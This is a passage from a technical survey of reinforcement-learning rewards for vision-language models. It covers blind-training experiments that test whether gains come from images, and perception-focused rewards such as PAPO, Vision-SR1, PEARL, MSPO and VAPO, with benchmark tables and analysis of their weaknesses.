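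Box rewards come closer to checking what the model saw, because the answer is a place in the image. But they don't check whether the model's reasoning describes what is there. Liu, Ji and colleagues used GPT-5 to check the reasoning on 995 ReasonSeg questions. Their best model's description did not fit the object inside its own box in 142 cases, compared with 194 for the earlier VisionReasoner model.

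## What models learn when the image is removed from training

Blind training tests whether a model's improvement comes from its training images. Researchers train one copy of the model normally and another with the images deleted or blanked, keep the questions and the reward the same, and then test both copies with real images. Any improvement in the blind copy cannot have come from the training images. mDPO used this control on preference pairs, and several experiments from 2026 applied it to verifiable rewards.

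In blind testing, a model trains with images and is tested without them, which shows whether its answers depend on the image. This is a different experiment from blind training, which shows whether the model's improvement from training depended on the images, and the same model can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Geometry problems without the diagrams

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K, a set of about 3,000 geometry problems with diagrams. They ran 100 steps of GRPO with a reward for correct answers and left the vision encoder unchanged. One version was trained with the real diagrams, and the others with a caption written without knowledge of the question, no image, or a plain grey canvas. Before this training, the model answered 17.5 percent of the 601 test questions correctly. The table gives each version's gain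 in percentage points, averaged over three training runs.

| Shown with each training question | Gain when tested with real diagrams | Share of the real-diagram gain | Gain when tested with grey canvases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real diagram | 23.8 | 100% | 1.9 |
| Caption | 17.1 | 72% | 2.4 |
| Nothing | 13.7 | 57% | 1.5 |
| Grey canvas | 12.5 | 52% | 1.4 |

Training with grey canvases recovered between 48 and 55 percent of the gain in each of the three runs. The share was higher for the 7-billion-parameter model, at 78 percent. Its accuracy rose by 24.8 points with real diagrams and 19.3 points with grey canvases. The 95 percent interval for that share, 64 to 92 percent, reflects only the choice of test questions, because the model was trained once with each kind of image.

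A policy can learn from a blank canvas because it still gets some answers right. The untrained 3B model answered 9 percent of the test questions correctly when given a grey canvas. If it had the same 9 percent chance on every training question, about 38 percent of its groups of five answers would contain both right and wrong ones. When only one of the five answers is right, it gets an advantage of +2, and training reinforces the whole response, including any valid geometric reasoning in it.

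### A gain that needs an image but did not come from one

The model trained on grey canvases improved by 12.5 points when tested with real diagrams and by 1.4 points when tested without them. It saw no diagrams in training, so the larger gain cannot come from having learned to use them there.

Training on grey canvases can improve accuracy on geometry problems because only some of the steps in solving them require the diagram. Suppose the untrained model reads the diagram correctly half of the time and, when it does, reasons its way to the answer 35 percent of the time. Its accuracy is then 17.5 percent. If training on grey canvases raises the reasoning rate to 60 percent and leaves the reading rate unchanged, accuracy rises to 30 percent, which is what the grey-canvas version scored. When the model is tested without a diagram, better reasoning helps little because most of the information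 it needs is missing. The reading and reasoning rates are invented, but improving any skill used after reading the diagram would produce the same pattern.

The remaining gap between training on real diagrams and training on grey canvases isn't a pure measure of visual learning either. The untrained model is right about twice as often with the diagram, so by the same calculation about 62 percent of its groups would be mixed, compared with 38 percent without it. A model that sees the diagrams during training therefore gets more feedback on its reasoning as well as on how it reads them. Blind training shows how much a model can gain without images, but not whether the normally trained model got that part of its gain in the same way.

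### Physics problems that need their diagrams

Some Geometry3K problems may give most of the information needed to solve them in the text. In *SeePhys Pro*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to exclude such problems by having GPT-5-mini select about 8,000 physics questions that need their image. They then trained Qwen3-VL-4B on these questions, once with the original images and once with black ones.

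The test has 1,000 physics problems, each in four forms. The first is entirely text. In the second, a diagram replaces the description of the physical set-up, such as how a circuit is wired. In the third, the diagram also includes the labels and quantities. The fourth puts everything, including the handwritten question, into one image. The physics and the answer are the same in all four forms.

| Qwen3-VL-4B | All text | All image | Gap |
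|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9% | 6.4% | 3.5 |
| Trained with images | 18.3% | 10.8% | 7.5 |
| Trained with black images | 20.9% | 13.0% | 7.9 |

Training on black images worked at least as well as training on real ones, even for problems that exist only as images. Training on real images also widened the gap between the model's scores on the text and visual forms of the problems, which should have narrowed if the model had learned to read diagrams. Part of the gap widened simply because both scores rose, since a gap doubles when both scores double. But accuracy on the visual form also fell as a share of accuracy on the text form, from 65 percent before training to 59 percent after training on real images and 62 percent after training on black ones.

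Much stronger models have the same weakness. Xiang and colleagues tested fifteen models, and average accuracy fell from 49.2 percent on the text form to 35.8 percent on the fully visual one. More than half of the drop came when the labels and quantities moved into the diagram. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 67.4 to 53.0 percent. On a subset of 200 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell only from 71.0 to 66.5 percent, and 100 high-school students did slightly better on the visual form than on the text.

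Filtering the questions one by one didn't prevent models from learning without images, because a question that can't be answered without its image can still be useful practice. For example, nobody can work out the current in a particular circuit without seeing the circuit, but thousands of circuit problems share the same laws, units and typical sizes of answer, and a policy that learns these will be right more often.

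On PhyX and OlympiadBench, two other benchmarks with physics problems, Qwen3-VL-4B gained clearly more from normal training with images than from blind training, but on several mathematics tests blind training matched or beat normal training. These comparisons use each run's best score at any point, which favours runs whose scores fluctuate.

### Format, text cues or existing ability

Some of the gain from training on grey canvases may come from learning the answer format. An untrained model may work out an answer but state it in a way the checker can't find, and it can learn the right format without any images. On 104 of the 601 Geometry3K questions, the checker could not extract an answer from the untrained 3B model's response. Those questions account for about a third of the grey-canvas gain. On the other 497, training on grey canvases still produced 51 percent of the gain from training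 on real diagrams.

Xiang and colleagues also checked whether format explains the gain from training without images, by measuring only the improvement that came after the format reward had passed 90 percent. From that point, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained another 21.2 points with images and 19.1 without on MMK12, a test of school mathematics. On MathVerse, a test of visual mathematics, it gained 9.6 points with images and 3.9 without. Format therefore explains some of the gain without images, but not most of it.

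Cues in the text are a more plausible explanation for the gains. Xiang and colleagues deleted increasing amounts of the question text during blind training. Qwen3-VL-4B still gained up to 26.6 points on MathVerse and 19.0 on MMK12 with a quarter of the text deleted, but close to zero with all of it deleted. The physics results were noisier but also ended near zero. Deleting only the answer options lowered the gains in mathematics, so the model could probably infer some answers from the options. In physics, no single kind of text accounted for the gains.

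This experiment shows that blind gains come from the text, but not whether the policy learns to guess answers from the wording or benefits from practising on the problem. Deleting the question removes both the clues and the problem. Testing without images separates the two explanations better, because a policy that had learned to guess from the wording would score higher on such a test after training. On Geometry3K the blind-trained models hardly improved on this test, so guessing explains little of the gain on that dataset.

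Practice at reasoning fits the evidence better. In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) also trained models on Geometry3K, and corrupted the training data in three ways. They blanked the images, swapped each image for a random one from the dataset, or kept the images and removed the conditions and questions from the text. They tested every version on four mathematics benchmarks with the images and text intact.

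| Training data | 3B model, average accuracy | 7B model, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 39.7% | 50.9% |
| Intact | 44.7% | 53.5% |
| Blank images | 42.3% | 53.2% |
| Random images | 42.5% | 54.2% |
| Text removed | 42.3% | 53.5% |

For the 3B model, each kind of corrupted data produced about half the normal gain, close to the share that Ye and colleagues found. For the 7B model, all four versions were within 1.1 points of each other, too close to rank. Blank images also produced most of the gain on two other training sets, one of mixed mathematics problems and one of simple rendered objects.

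In the version without text, the policy could still find a problem to solve because many geometry diagrams show the given lengths and mark the unknown with a question mark. Training helped when either the image or most of the text was missing, but not in Xiang and colleagues' experiment, where both were missing. The two studies used different models and data, but together their results suggest that the policy needs some problem to reason about, whether it comes from the image or the text.

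Zhang and colleagues argue that this kind of training mainly amplifies reasoning that the language model could already do. One piece of evidence is that the 7B model trained on intact data gained 5.0 points on the MathVerse problems that state most of their information in text, but only 0.8 and 1.7 points on the two groups that depend most on the image.

It is unclear whether the policy learned new reasoning or only began using its existing reasoning more reliably, because final accuracy can't distinguish the two. All of these training experiments used Alibaba's Qwen models, and a model family that is weaker at mathematics might have less existing ability for training to amplify.

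### Reading a value and finding a point

Ye and colleagues made a more direct test of visual skills than geometry problems, using pairs of images that differ in one fact. The question is the same for both images, but the correct answer is different. A model scores only if it gets both right, so one that ignores the image scores zero because it gives the same answer twice.

In one task, an arrow marks a point on a plot and the model has to read its value. Before training, the 3B model got 32.0 percent of these pairs right. Training on Geometry3K raised that by 14.3 points with real diagrams and by 13.8 points with grey canvases in their place. A grey canvas contains no values to read, so at least 13.8 points of the improvement must come from an ability the model already had.

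In another task, the model must find a named point and read its coordinate. The untrained model scored 45.5 percent. Training with real diagrams raised the score by 1.8 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, and training with grey canvases lowered it by 2.8 points.

The three grey-canvas runs each failed 45 to 51 pairs that the untrained model had solved, and 39 of those pairs were common to all three. The runs also nearly always gave the same wrong answer, and in 14 cases they answered 1 where the correct coordinate was −1. Models trained with real diagrams made many of the same mistakes, so something other than the training images must be the cause.

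Longer training made the decline worse. Ye and colleagues trained the 3B model with real diagrams for 400 steps, in two runs, and tested it during each run.

| Training steps | Geometry3K accuracy, two runs | Named points found and read, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5% | 45.5% |
| 100 | 43.1%, 42.8% | 47.7%, 46.5% |
| 200 | 48.3%, 49.6% | 45.0%, 44.7% |
| 400 | 43.6%, 45.3% | 40.7%, 41.3% |

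By step 400, accuracy on Geometry3K was still about 27 points above its starting level, but the model was worse at finding a named point than before any training. Ye and colleagues call this "grounding corrosion". In the first run, the benchmark score was almost the same at step 400 as at step 100, even though 137 of the 601 questions had switched between right and wrong.

The cause is unknown because, unlike the shorter runs, these runs trained the vision encoder along with the language model, used unfiltered problems and added a reward for format. There was also no blind run of the same length for comparison.

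The 7B model did better. After 100 steps with real diagrams, its score on named points rose 3.5 percentage points from 76.8 percent, and its score on a freshly generated copy of the task rose 3.8. With grey canvases the changes were 1.2 and 1.3 points, small enough to be chance. Real images can apparently improve grounding, even in a model that gets most of its benchmark gain without them. But on the original task, real diagrams beat grey canvases by only 14 pairs out of 600, with one training run of each kind. Ye and colleagues got a far larger effect from generated coordinate scenes, described in a later section, where almost nothing can be guessed from the text.

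### Removing the images only at the test

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Deltas*, report a more drastic result to motivate a training method that makes models use the image. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with images and removed or blanked them only at test time. After training with GRPO, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 62.0 percent with the original images, 59.8 percent with black or white ones and 58.3 percent with text alone. After DAPO, the three figures were 55.8, 55.4 and 56.3 percent. Gao and colleagues conclude that the trained models had become "blind reasoners".

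Gao and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with the other experiments. Their GRPO model scored 65.5 percent on MathVista with images and 64.8 percent with blank ones. Zhang and colleagues trained the same starting model with GRPO on Geometry3K, and its MathVista score fell from 70.0 to 33.4 percent when the images were blank. On Geometry3K, Gao and colleagues' model scored 34.1 percent from text alone, while Ye and colleagues' normally trained 7B model scored 12.5 percent with a grey canvas.

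Different training data could explain part of this threefold difference, but probably not all of it. Gao and colleagues also found that covering random patches of the image lowered the untrained model's Geometry3K score from 33.8 to 8.0 percent, so its score clearly depended on the image before training. Two independent studies found that trained models lose most of their accuracy on these problems without images, and their result is safer to rely on until someone explains the discrepancy.

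### Medical images

Medical questions are a harder case for visual training because their wording often narrows down the diagnosis. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One had no medical training. The other two were trained with verifiable rewards, one on about 23,000 medical questions without images and the other on PMC-VQA, a set of medical questions with images.

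Zafar and colleagues asked each model 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, using the correct image, a blank one and one belonging to a different question. These are the results for VQA-RAD, which covers radiology:

| Medical training | Correct image | Blank image | Wrong image | Answers that changed with the wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 44% | 45% | 43% |
| Text only | 63% | 51% | 49% | 42% |
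| With images | 63% | 44% | 46% | 29% |

The models trained with and without images both scored 63 percent. This is weaker evidence than a blind-training experiment provides, because the two models learned from different questions, and the text-only set may have been better. With 100 test questions, each score also has a margin of error of nearly 10 points.

Zafar and colleagues stress that the text-trained model kept 81 percent of its accuracy when the image was blank, but the model without medical training kept the same share (44 out of 54), so this result reflects the benchmark more than the training. The image-trained model scored 17 points higher with the correct image than with a wrong one, compared with only 9 points for the model without medical training. It changed its answer less often (29 percent versus 43 percent), which Zafar and colleagues interpret as a loss of grounding, but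 its changes helped more.

PMC-VQA provides much clearer evidence that models learn from text cues. Training on the dataset's own questions and images raised accuracy from 50 to 57 percent when the model was tested with the correct image, and from 29 to 48 percent when it was tested with a blank one. The model evidently learned mostly from the wording of the questions. On Geometry3K, by contrast, accuracy without images barely changed, so the best explanation for a gain depends on the dataset.

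The models kept describing images whether or not the images affected their answers. Between 68 and 74 percent of responses contained a visual observation that was not in the question, such as a shadow on the left side. Zafar and colleagues count an observation as unsupported if the model gives the same final answer when it sees a different image. The untrained model made unsupported observations in 38 percent of all its responses, the text-trained model in 40 percent and the image-trained model in 43 percent.

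The measure overstates the problem, because two patients can both have a normal liver, and a model that reads both scans carefully should then give the same answer for each. But it does catch real failures, as when both models were asked whether a liver was normal and were given a chest X-ray by mistake. The text-trained model wrote that a chest X-ray doesn't show the liver in detail, but still reported that the liver appeared normal. The image-trained model answered that it could not tell.

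### Misleading captions and false starts

If training strengthens a model's use of text, it might also make the model easier to mislead with text. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested five models that other groups had built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. Most of the questions were about counting and spatial relations, such as how many chairs are in a picture or whether a lamp is above a table.

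The researchers picked a wrong answer to each question and misled the model in one of two ways. Sometimes they added a false caption, such as "This is an image with five chairs." Other times they wrote the first two sentences of the model's reasoning, which restated the question and then stated the wrong answer as fact. The image was unchanged in both cases, so the model could still reach the right answer by checking it.

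Zhao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with written reasoning can make models less robust to such text, even as their benchmark scores rise. AI judges are similarly susceptible to plausible explanations. At least four of the five models had also had supervised training on worked reasoning, so comparing them with the original model can't show that the reward alone made them less robust.

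The models' final answers also followed from their reasoning less often. Zhao and colleagues had a text-only model, Qwen3-32B, check whether each answer followed from the reasoning before it, regardless of whether the answer was correct. In one case, a model concluded twice that a bedroom had one curtain, then chose the correct option, two.

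## Rewards for using the image

Blind training shows that a reward for correct answers can raise benchmark scores without teaching a model much about reading images. Several groups have therefore added a second training signal that should depend on the image. The simplest of these signals compare the model's outputs for an intact image and a damaged one, which requires no new labels. Others test what the model can report about the image, which takes more preparation but comes closer to checking whether the model reads the image correctly.

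### Comparing the full image with a masked one

If a response draws on the image, it should become less likely when most of the image is missing. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, turned this idea into a training method called PAPO. It takes each response o that the policy wrote, blacks out a random 60 percent of the image patches, and computes how probable the same response is with each version of the image. The objective that training maximises then gains the term

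$$\gamma\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(o \mid I,q)\,\|\,\pi(o \mid I_{\text{mask}},q)\big)$$

where q is the question and γ is a small weight, usually 0.01 or 0.02. This is the same kind of divergence as GRPO's drift penalty, but with the opposite sign, so it pushes the policy away from its own behaviour on the masked image.

The term measures how strongly the policy's output depends on the image, not whether the policy reads the image correctly. Suppose the policy correctly reads the bookshop's 2024 bar as 55,000, with a probability of 0.8 given the full chart and 0.1 given the masked one. The logarithm of the ratio is 2.1. If the policy instead misreads the bar as 60,000 with the same two probabilities, the logarithm is also 2.1, so the term favours both readings equally. Only the reward for the final answer can distinguish them, and it fails when two misreadings cancel out and leave the answer correct.

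Training with PAPO instead of GRPO raised the average of a 7-billion-parameter model's nine test scores from 58.8 to 61.7 percent. About 60 percent of that gain came from a single test of counting objects in rendered scenes, where accuracy rose from 73.9 to 89.8 percent. The other eight scores rose by 1.3 points on average. The largest relative gain in the paper, 17.5 percent, was over a DAPO run that collapsed late in training and averaged 55.0 percent. When Wang and colleagues stabilised that run without PAPO's term, it reached 62.3 percent, against 63.2 percent for PAPO.

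The PAPO paper attributed 67 percent of 200 errors by a GRPO-trained 3B model to perception, and reported that PAPO reduced the number of perception errors by 30.5 percent. On 60 of the questions where the GRPO model had made perception errors, PAPO answered 41 percent correctly and made another perception error on 24 percent. The GRPO model might also have corrected some of its errors on a second attempt, because the evaluation sampled answers at random. On OCRBench v2, which tests reading text in images, PAPO beat GRPO by less than one point at both model sizes.

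### How the masked-image term goes wrong

The divergence has no upper limit, so a policy can keep raising it at the expense of its other goals. With γ at 0.04, the 3B model averaged 34.4 percent, compared with 47.9 percent under plain GRPO. The 7B model collapsed with γ at 0.02. Its reasoning began to contain unrelated words and numbers, and the divergence varied 8.4 times as much from token to token as in the GRPO model. The two sets of probabilities can differ widely on such text, even though it doesn't help solve the problem. Blacking out the whole image made the model collapse sooner.

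As a collapse began, Wang and colleagues saw the entropy of the model's predictions rise with both images. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. They therefore subtracted a penalty for each:

$$-\,\eta_1 H[\pi] - \eta_2 H[\pi_{\text{mask}}]$$

The double entropy penalty prevented the 7B model from collapsing at γ = 0.02 and gave an average of 61.7 percent. Penalising only the full-image entropy gave 61.1 percent, and strengthening the pull towards the starting model gave 60.4 percent. The double penalty did not prevent collapse in a run with γ = 0.04.

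PAPO applies its term to every token, although most words in a solution would be the same without the image. Cho, Park and Park (2026), in *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?*, found that 3.2 percent of the reasoning tokens in responses to geometry problems accounted for 74 percent of the total effect of removing the image. VPPO, a token-level method from 2026, concentrates the policy update on tokens that depend heavily on the image.

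The differential method in *Thinking with Deltas* uses the original image, a masked version, and a third version with slight noise that leaves the content intact. Training pushes the outputs for the masked image away from the original outputs and pulls the outputs for the noisy image towards the original ones. Training on the noisy image discourages the policy from reacting to irrelevant noise, but it does not correct a policy that misreads a chart in the same way with and without the noise.

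### Descriptions that replace the image

A description can be tested by taking the image away and seeing whether it is enough to answer the question. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, have the policy do this in two passes. In the first, it receives the image I and question q and writes a description c, its reasoning and an answer. In the second, the same model receives only the question and the description, and answers again. The description earns

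$$r_{\text{visual}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f(c,q) = a^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where f(c, q) is the second answer and a* is the known one. Each pass has its own advantages, and the two losses carry equal weight.

Trained on the same 47,000 questions, the 7B model averaged 52.2 percent on seven tests with this reward and 50.7 percent with a reward for answers alone. MiMo-VL-7B gained more, rising from 46.0 to 49.5 percent, but nearly half of its gain came from one test of judging numbers and quantities by eye.

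The formula rewards any description that lets the second pass answer correctly, even if the description is false. For the bookshop chart, the description "sales rose by 15,000" earns the reward because the second pass only has to copy the number, so the policy can do all its reasoning inside the description. A description that wrongly gives the bars as 65,000 and 50,000 also earns the reward, since the difference is still right. If the wording of a question gives away its answer, any description earns the reward.

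Li and colleagues measured the language shortcut rate, the share of questions that the model answered correctly although Gemini 2.5 Flash could not derive the answer from the model's description. For the 7B model, the seven published rates average 8.7 percent both with and without the visual reward. The paper gives overall averages of 9.8 and 10.1 percent, perhaps because it weights the tests by size. The average of the 3B model's seven rates fell from 9.1 to 8.4 percent. Like the reward, the measure counts a description that leaks the answer as sufficient, so it cannot detect the most obvious way to exploit the reward.

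### Checking visible facts

Perception-R1, a 2025 method, compares the response with a list of facts that are visible in the image. A text-only judge decides whether the response reflects each one. In the version that Cho and colleagues give, the reward is the share of the M facts covered:

$$r = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} c_j$$

where c_j is 1 if the judge finds fact j in the response. If the facts are the heights of the two bars, the response that misread both gets zero for perception, even though its final answer is 15,000. The method resembles the rubric rewards described earlier, with criteria limited to what is visible. Replacing the judge with a search for keywords is cheaper but opens other ways to exploit the reward.

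Coverage counts only the listed facts that appear, so false statements don't lower the score. A policy can also raise its coverage by listing everything it detects in the image, even if its solution uses none of it.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, test perception separately from the solution. For each training problem, GPT-4.1 writes a checklist of short questions with known answers, such as what value the 2023 bar shows. Their method, PEARL, works as follows:

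1. The policy answers the whole checklist five times, without reasoning, and a program marks the answers.
2. These marks train the policy directly, with a tenth of the weight of the main objective.
3. If every answer was wrong, PEARL skips the original problem for now.
4. Otherwise the policy attempts the original problem, and PEARL multiplies the advantages of its responses by min(R, 0.5), where R is the average checklist score.

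The gate in the third step is easy to pass, since with four questions and five attempts at each, one correct answer in twenty is enough. The multiplier is stricter, because an R of 0.05 leaves the update at a tenth of its maximum strength. But the multiplier is the same for every response in the group, and the checklist answers are separate from those responses. If the policy usually reads the bookshop chart correctly, the one response that misread both bars and still reached 15,000 gets the same positive advantage as one that read them correctly. PEARL therefore limits training on images that the policy cannot read, but does not identify which responses misread them.

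On six reasoning benchmarks, the 7B model averaged 44.2 percent with GRPO and 47.9 percent with PEARL. Adding only the checklist reward to GRPO gave 45.8 percent. Also changing how training filters questions and dropping the drift penalty raised the average to 46.7 percent, and adding the gate and multiplier raised it to 47.9. With the checklist reward's weight set to zero, the average was 44.8 percent, so the gate and multiplier help little unless the model is also trained directly on the visual questions.

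Zhang and colleagues also report that PEARL raised the average score on seven general and perception tests from 62.1 to 68.0 percent. The lower score is from the model before PEARL training, so ordinary GRPO might have produced part of the gain.

### Sending the perception reward to the vision encoder

In ordinary GRPO, every part of the VLM that is in training receives the same advantage. If the encoder represents the bars accurately and the language model then makes a mistake in the subtraction, the update discourages what both did. Cho and colleagues separate the two signals in a method called MSPO. A checklist reward trains the vision encoder, while the reward for the final answer trains the language model and the projector that connects it to the encoder:

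$$J = J_{\text{answer}}(\theta_P, \theta_L;\, A^{\text{answer}}) + J_{\text{checklist}}(\theta_V;\, A^{\text{checklist}})$$

Here θ_V, θ_P and θ_L are the adjustable parameters of the encoder, projector and language model. Each term updates only the parameters it lists.

GPT-5.6 Luna writes the checklists. Cho and colleagues had it leave out questions that need a calculation or that the problem text already answers, both of which PEARL's instructions allow. The policy answers each checklist 12 times. An attempt gets a positive reward if more than 70 percent of its answers are correct and a negative one otherwise, and the size depends on how strongly the score supports that verdict. With s correct answers out of K, the reward is

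$$r = \pm\,\big|\,2\Pr(\phi > 0.7 \mid s, K) - 1\,\big|$$

where φ is the model's underlying chance of answering such a question correctly, with all values equally likely beforehand. On a four-question checklist, four correct answers earn +0.66, three earn +0.06 and two earn −0.67. Three out of four is above the threshold, but it is weak evidence that the true rate is too.

Training on Geometry3K raised the 3B model's average over seven benchmarks to 35.2 percent with GRPO and 37.2 percent with MSPO. The next table shows the results when Cho and colleagues applied the signals elsewhere.

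| Reward that trains the encoder | Reward that trains the projector and language model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Final answer | 35.2% |
| None (encoder frozen) | Final answer | 35.9% |
| Both | Final answer | 36.1% |
| Both | Both | 34.0% |
| Checklist | Final answer | 37.2% |

Freezing the encoder worked slightly better than training it on final answers, which supports StepFun's decision to freeze it throughout reinforcement learning. MSPO's lead over a frozen encoder did not hold at every setting. Cho and colleagues tried 35 combinations of the threshold and the weight of the checklist signal. All of them beat GRPO, but 11 did no better than the frozen encoder.

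The separation is also incomplete. Every checklist answer passes through the projector and the language model, so training can penalize the encoder for a detail that it represented well but the language model overlooked. The language model still learns only from final answers, so it is rewarded as strongly as before for a response that misreads both bars but reaches 15,000.

### Keeping long reasoning tied to the image

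As a response gets longer, the model's own words make up a larger share of its context. Tian and colleagues interrupted three reasoning models at intermediate points and made them answer immediately. Accuracy first rose with more reasoning, then levelled off or fell. On two tests that depend heavily on visual detail, accuracy ended more than two points below its peak.

Tian and colleagues use the term "visual forgetting" for a model's declining attention to an image as it reasons. When they stopped Vision-R1 at several earlier points in its reasoning and made it answer, it correctly answered, at least once, most of the questions it had originally missed through perception errors. This result overstates the harm from long reasoning, because one correct answer was enough to count and one of the tests consists of yes/no questions, where guesses are often right. But the model's attention to the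 visual tokens also fell steadily as it wrote, and showing it the image again at four points in its reasoning raised average accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points.

Their training method, VAPO, tests whether the policy can still use the image partway through its reasoning. GPT-5 writes 20 short claims about each image, half of them false, without seeing the question. After the policy has written a response, the method cuts it off at 20 random positions and asks at each whether a claim is true. Let s_k be 1 if the judgment at position a_k is correct, and T the length of the response. The reward is

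$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + R_{\text{format}} + 0.1\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{answer correct}]\cdot \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = e^{1.5\,a_k/T}$$

A claim at the end of the response counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start. Only correct answers receive the extra term, because otherwise the policy could keep its perception score high by hardly reasoning.

As with format rewards, a weight as small as 0.1 can have a large effect under GRPO. When all eight answers to a question are correct, an answer check alone gives no training signal, but VAPO still favours the answers with higher perception scores. Some of VAPO's signal will be noise, because the claims and positions are random.

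Average accuracy was 51.5 percent after GRPO, 53.2 after DAPO and 55.9 after VAPO. The claims alone do not explain VAPO's gain. In a smaller experiment with 5,000 training examples and five claims for each, adding the claims as ordinary training questions raised the average from 49.0 to 49.3 percent, while using them inside the reasoning raised it to 51.0. More attention to the image evidently doesn't make the reading more accurate. In the full-size experiment, rewarding the policy for attending more to visual tokens, without checking any claims, gave an average of 51.8 percent on six tests, compared with 51.6 for GRPO and 56.0 for VAPO.

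VAPO's results also depended on the type of claim, with 50.6 percent for claims related to the question and 52.5 for claims written without it. In PEARL's experiments, by contrast, a checklist tied to the question did better, reaching 47.9 percent against 45.5 for a more exhaustive one based on a description of the image. Timing may explain the difference. The policy answers PEARL's checklist before it starts reasoning, whereas in VAPO it may be able to judge a related claim from what it has just written.

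After training, the policy judged about 90 percent of claims correctly even late in its reasoning, where the untrained model was close to guessing. Practice with true/false claims may explain part of this improvement. The test also doesn't show that the policy used the image in its solution. If the policy misread both bars of the bookshop chart, it could still correctly confirm that the chart has two bars and a title, and it would receive the extra reward as long as its final answer matched the reference answer.

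### Costs and comparisons

All six methods need the known answer to each training question. They differ in what else they require.

| Method | Extra labels for each image | Outside model | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPO | None | None | 19% over GRPO (3B), 42% (7B) |
| Vision-SR1 | None | None | 24% over GRPO (7B) |
| Perception-R1 | List of visible facts | Judge for every response | About 59 minutes per step over GRPO |
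| PEARL | Checklist with answers | GPT-4.1, once | None compared with DAPO |
| MSPO | Checklist with answers | GPT-5.6 Luna, once | About 26 minutes per step over GRPO |
| VAPO | 20 true or false claims | GPT-5, once | 2.5% over GRPO |

The times for Perception-R1 and MSPO come from Cho and colleagues' 3B runs on a single graphics processor. VAPO takes little time because each check needs only one token of output, although preparing its claims took another 38 minutes. The claims do not have to come from a leading model, since training with claims from the open Qwen2.5-VL-32B gave a result within 0.2 points of training with GPT-5's claims. Human checkers found that about 3 percent of GPT-5's labels were wrong, and the policy loses reward whenever it correctly judges a mislabeled claim.

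Two of the papers also tested rival methods. Each column below averages a different set of benchmarks, so the scores are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Cho and colleagues, 3B | Cho and colleagues, 7B | Zhang and colleagues, 3B | Zhang and colleagues, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.2% | 42.0% | 34.8% | 44.2% |
| PAPO | 35.5% | 41.1% | 36.0% | 45.8% |
| VPPO | 35.4% | 42.0% | – | – |
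| Perception-R1 | 34.8% | 41.3% | – | – |
| Vision-SR1 | – | – | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| PEARL | – | – | 39.8% | 47.9% |
| MSPO | 37.2% | 44.0% | – | – |

In both papers, the group's own method has the highest average at both model sizes, though not always by much. In Zhang and colleagues' 3B tests, a version of PAPO built on DAPO instead of GRPO reached 39.2 percent, close to PEARL's 39.8, but at 7B it reached only 44.4 percent. Every rival method in the table gains little over GRPO or falls behind it in at least one column. Developers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, and Perception-R1 was also at a disadvantage because only 1,442 of the 2,101 training problems had the annotations it needs.

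Only Cho and colleagues directly compare these methods on perception. They asked several trained 3B models 943 checklist questions about geometry diagrams kept out of training, repeating each question 12 times. MSPO answered 62.6 percent correctly and PAPO 61.1 percent. The 1.5-point lead is modest, given that MSPO, unlike PAPO, had trained on questions of exactly this kind. On two tests of everyday questions about photographs and general knowledge, MSPO averaged 61.4 percent, while GRPO and the untrained model both averaged 60.9 percent.

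## Puzzles and generated scenes as sources of reward

Every method in the previous section needs a known answer for each training question, and several also need a list of facts about each image. A program that alters an image and generates a question about what changed can also supply the answer with almost no work.

### Turning an image into a puzzle

In the mid-2010s, computer-vision researchers began using such puzzles to train image networks without labels, an approach called self-supervised learning. Several groups have since turned the puzzles into rewards for VLMs:

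- Rotation: the program turns a photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the model names the angle.
- Jigsaw: the program cuts the photograph into tiles and shuffles them, and the model works out where each tile belongs.
- Hidden patch: the program blanks out part of the photograph, and the model picks the missing piece from several candidates.
- Caption error: the program changes one detail in a caption, and the model finds the mistake.

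The caption puzzle needs an accurate caption to start from, while the others need only the image. ViCrit, a 2025 method, trains the policy on caption puzzles. Li, Fan and colleagues used similar edits to train a reward model.

A policy that places four tiles of a three-by-three jigsaw correctly earns 0 under exact matching and 4/9 under partial credit. Exact matching gives a weak model little to learn from, because nine tiles have 362,880 possible arrangements. *Agentic Jigsaw Interaction Learning for Enhancing Visual Perception and Reasoning* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed only 0.4 percent of such jigsaws. At that rate, about 3 percent of groups of eight answers would contain a correct one. With partial credit, rewards vary within most groups.

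Partial credit can also reward a model for doing nothing. The test jigsaws started with between zero and seven tiles already in place, so returning them unchanged would have scored 0.39 on average, higher than the model's average of 0.31. For training, Zeng and colleagues used two-by-two jigsaws with every tile out of place and counted only complete solutions as correct.

### Five training experiments

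Five groups trained VLMs on puzzles and tested them on ordinary benchmarks. All used Qwen2.5-VL models, and most also tried at least one other model family or version. Each group chose its own tests, so the scores are not comparable between rows. COCO is a large collection of everyday photographs.

| Method | Puzzles | Training images | Average score before and after | Compared with ordinary verifiable rewards? |
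|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw-R1 | Two-piece jigsaw | COCO | 69.6 to 73.2 (3B, four tests) | No |
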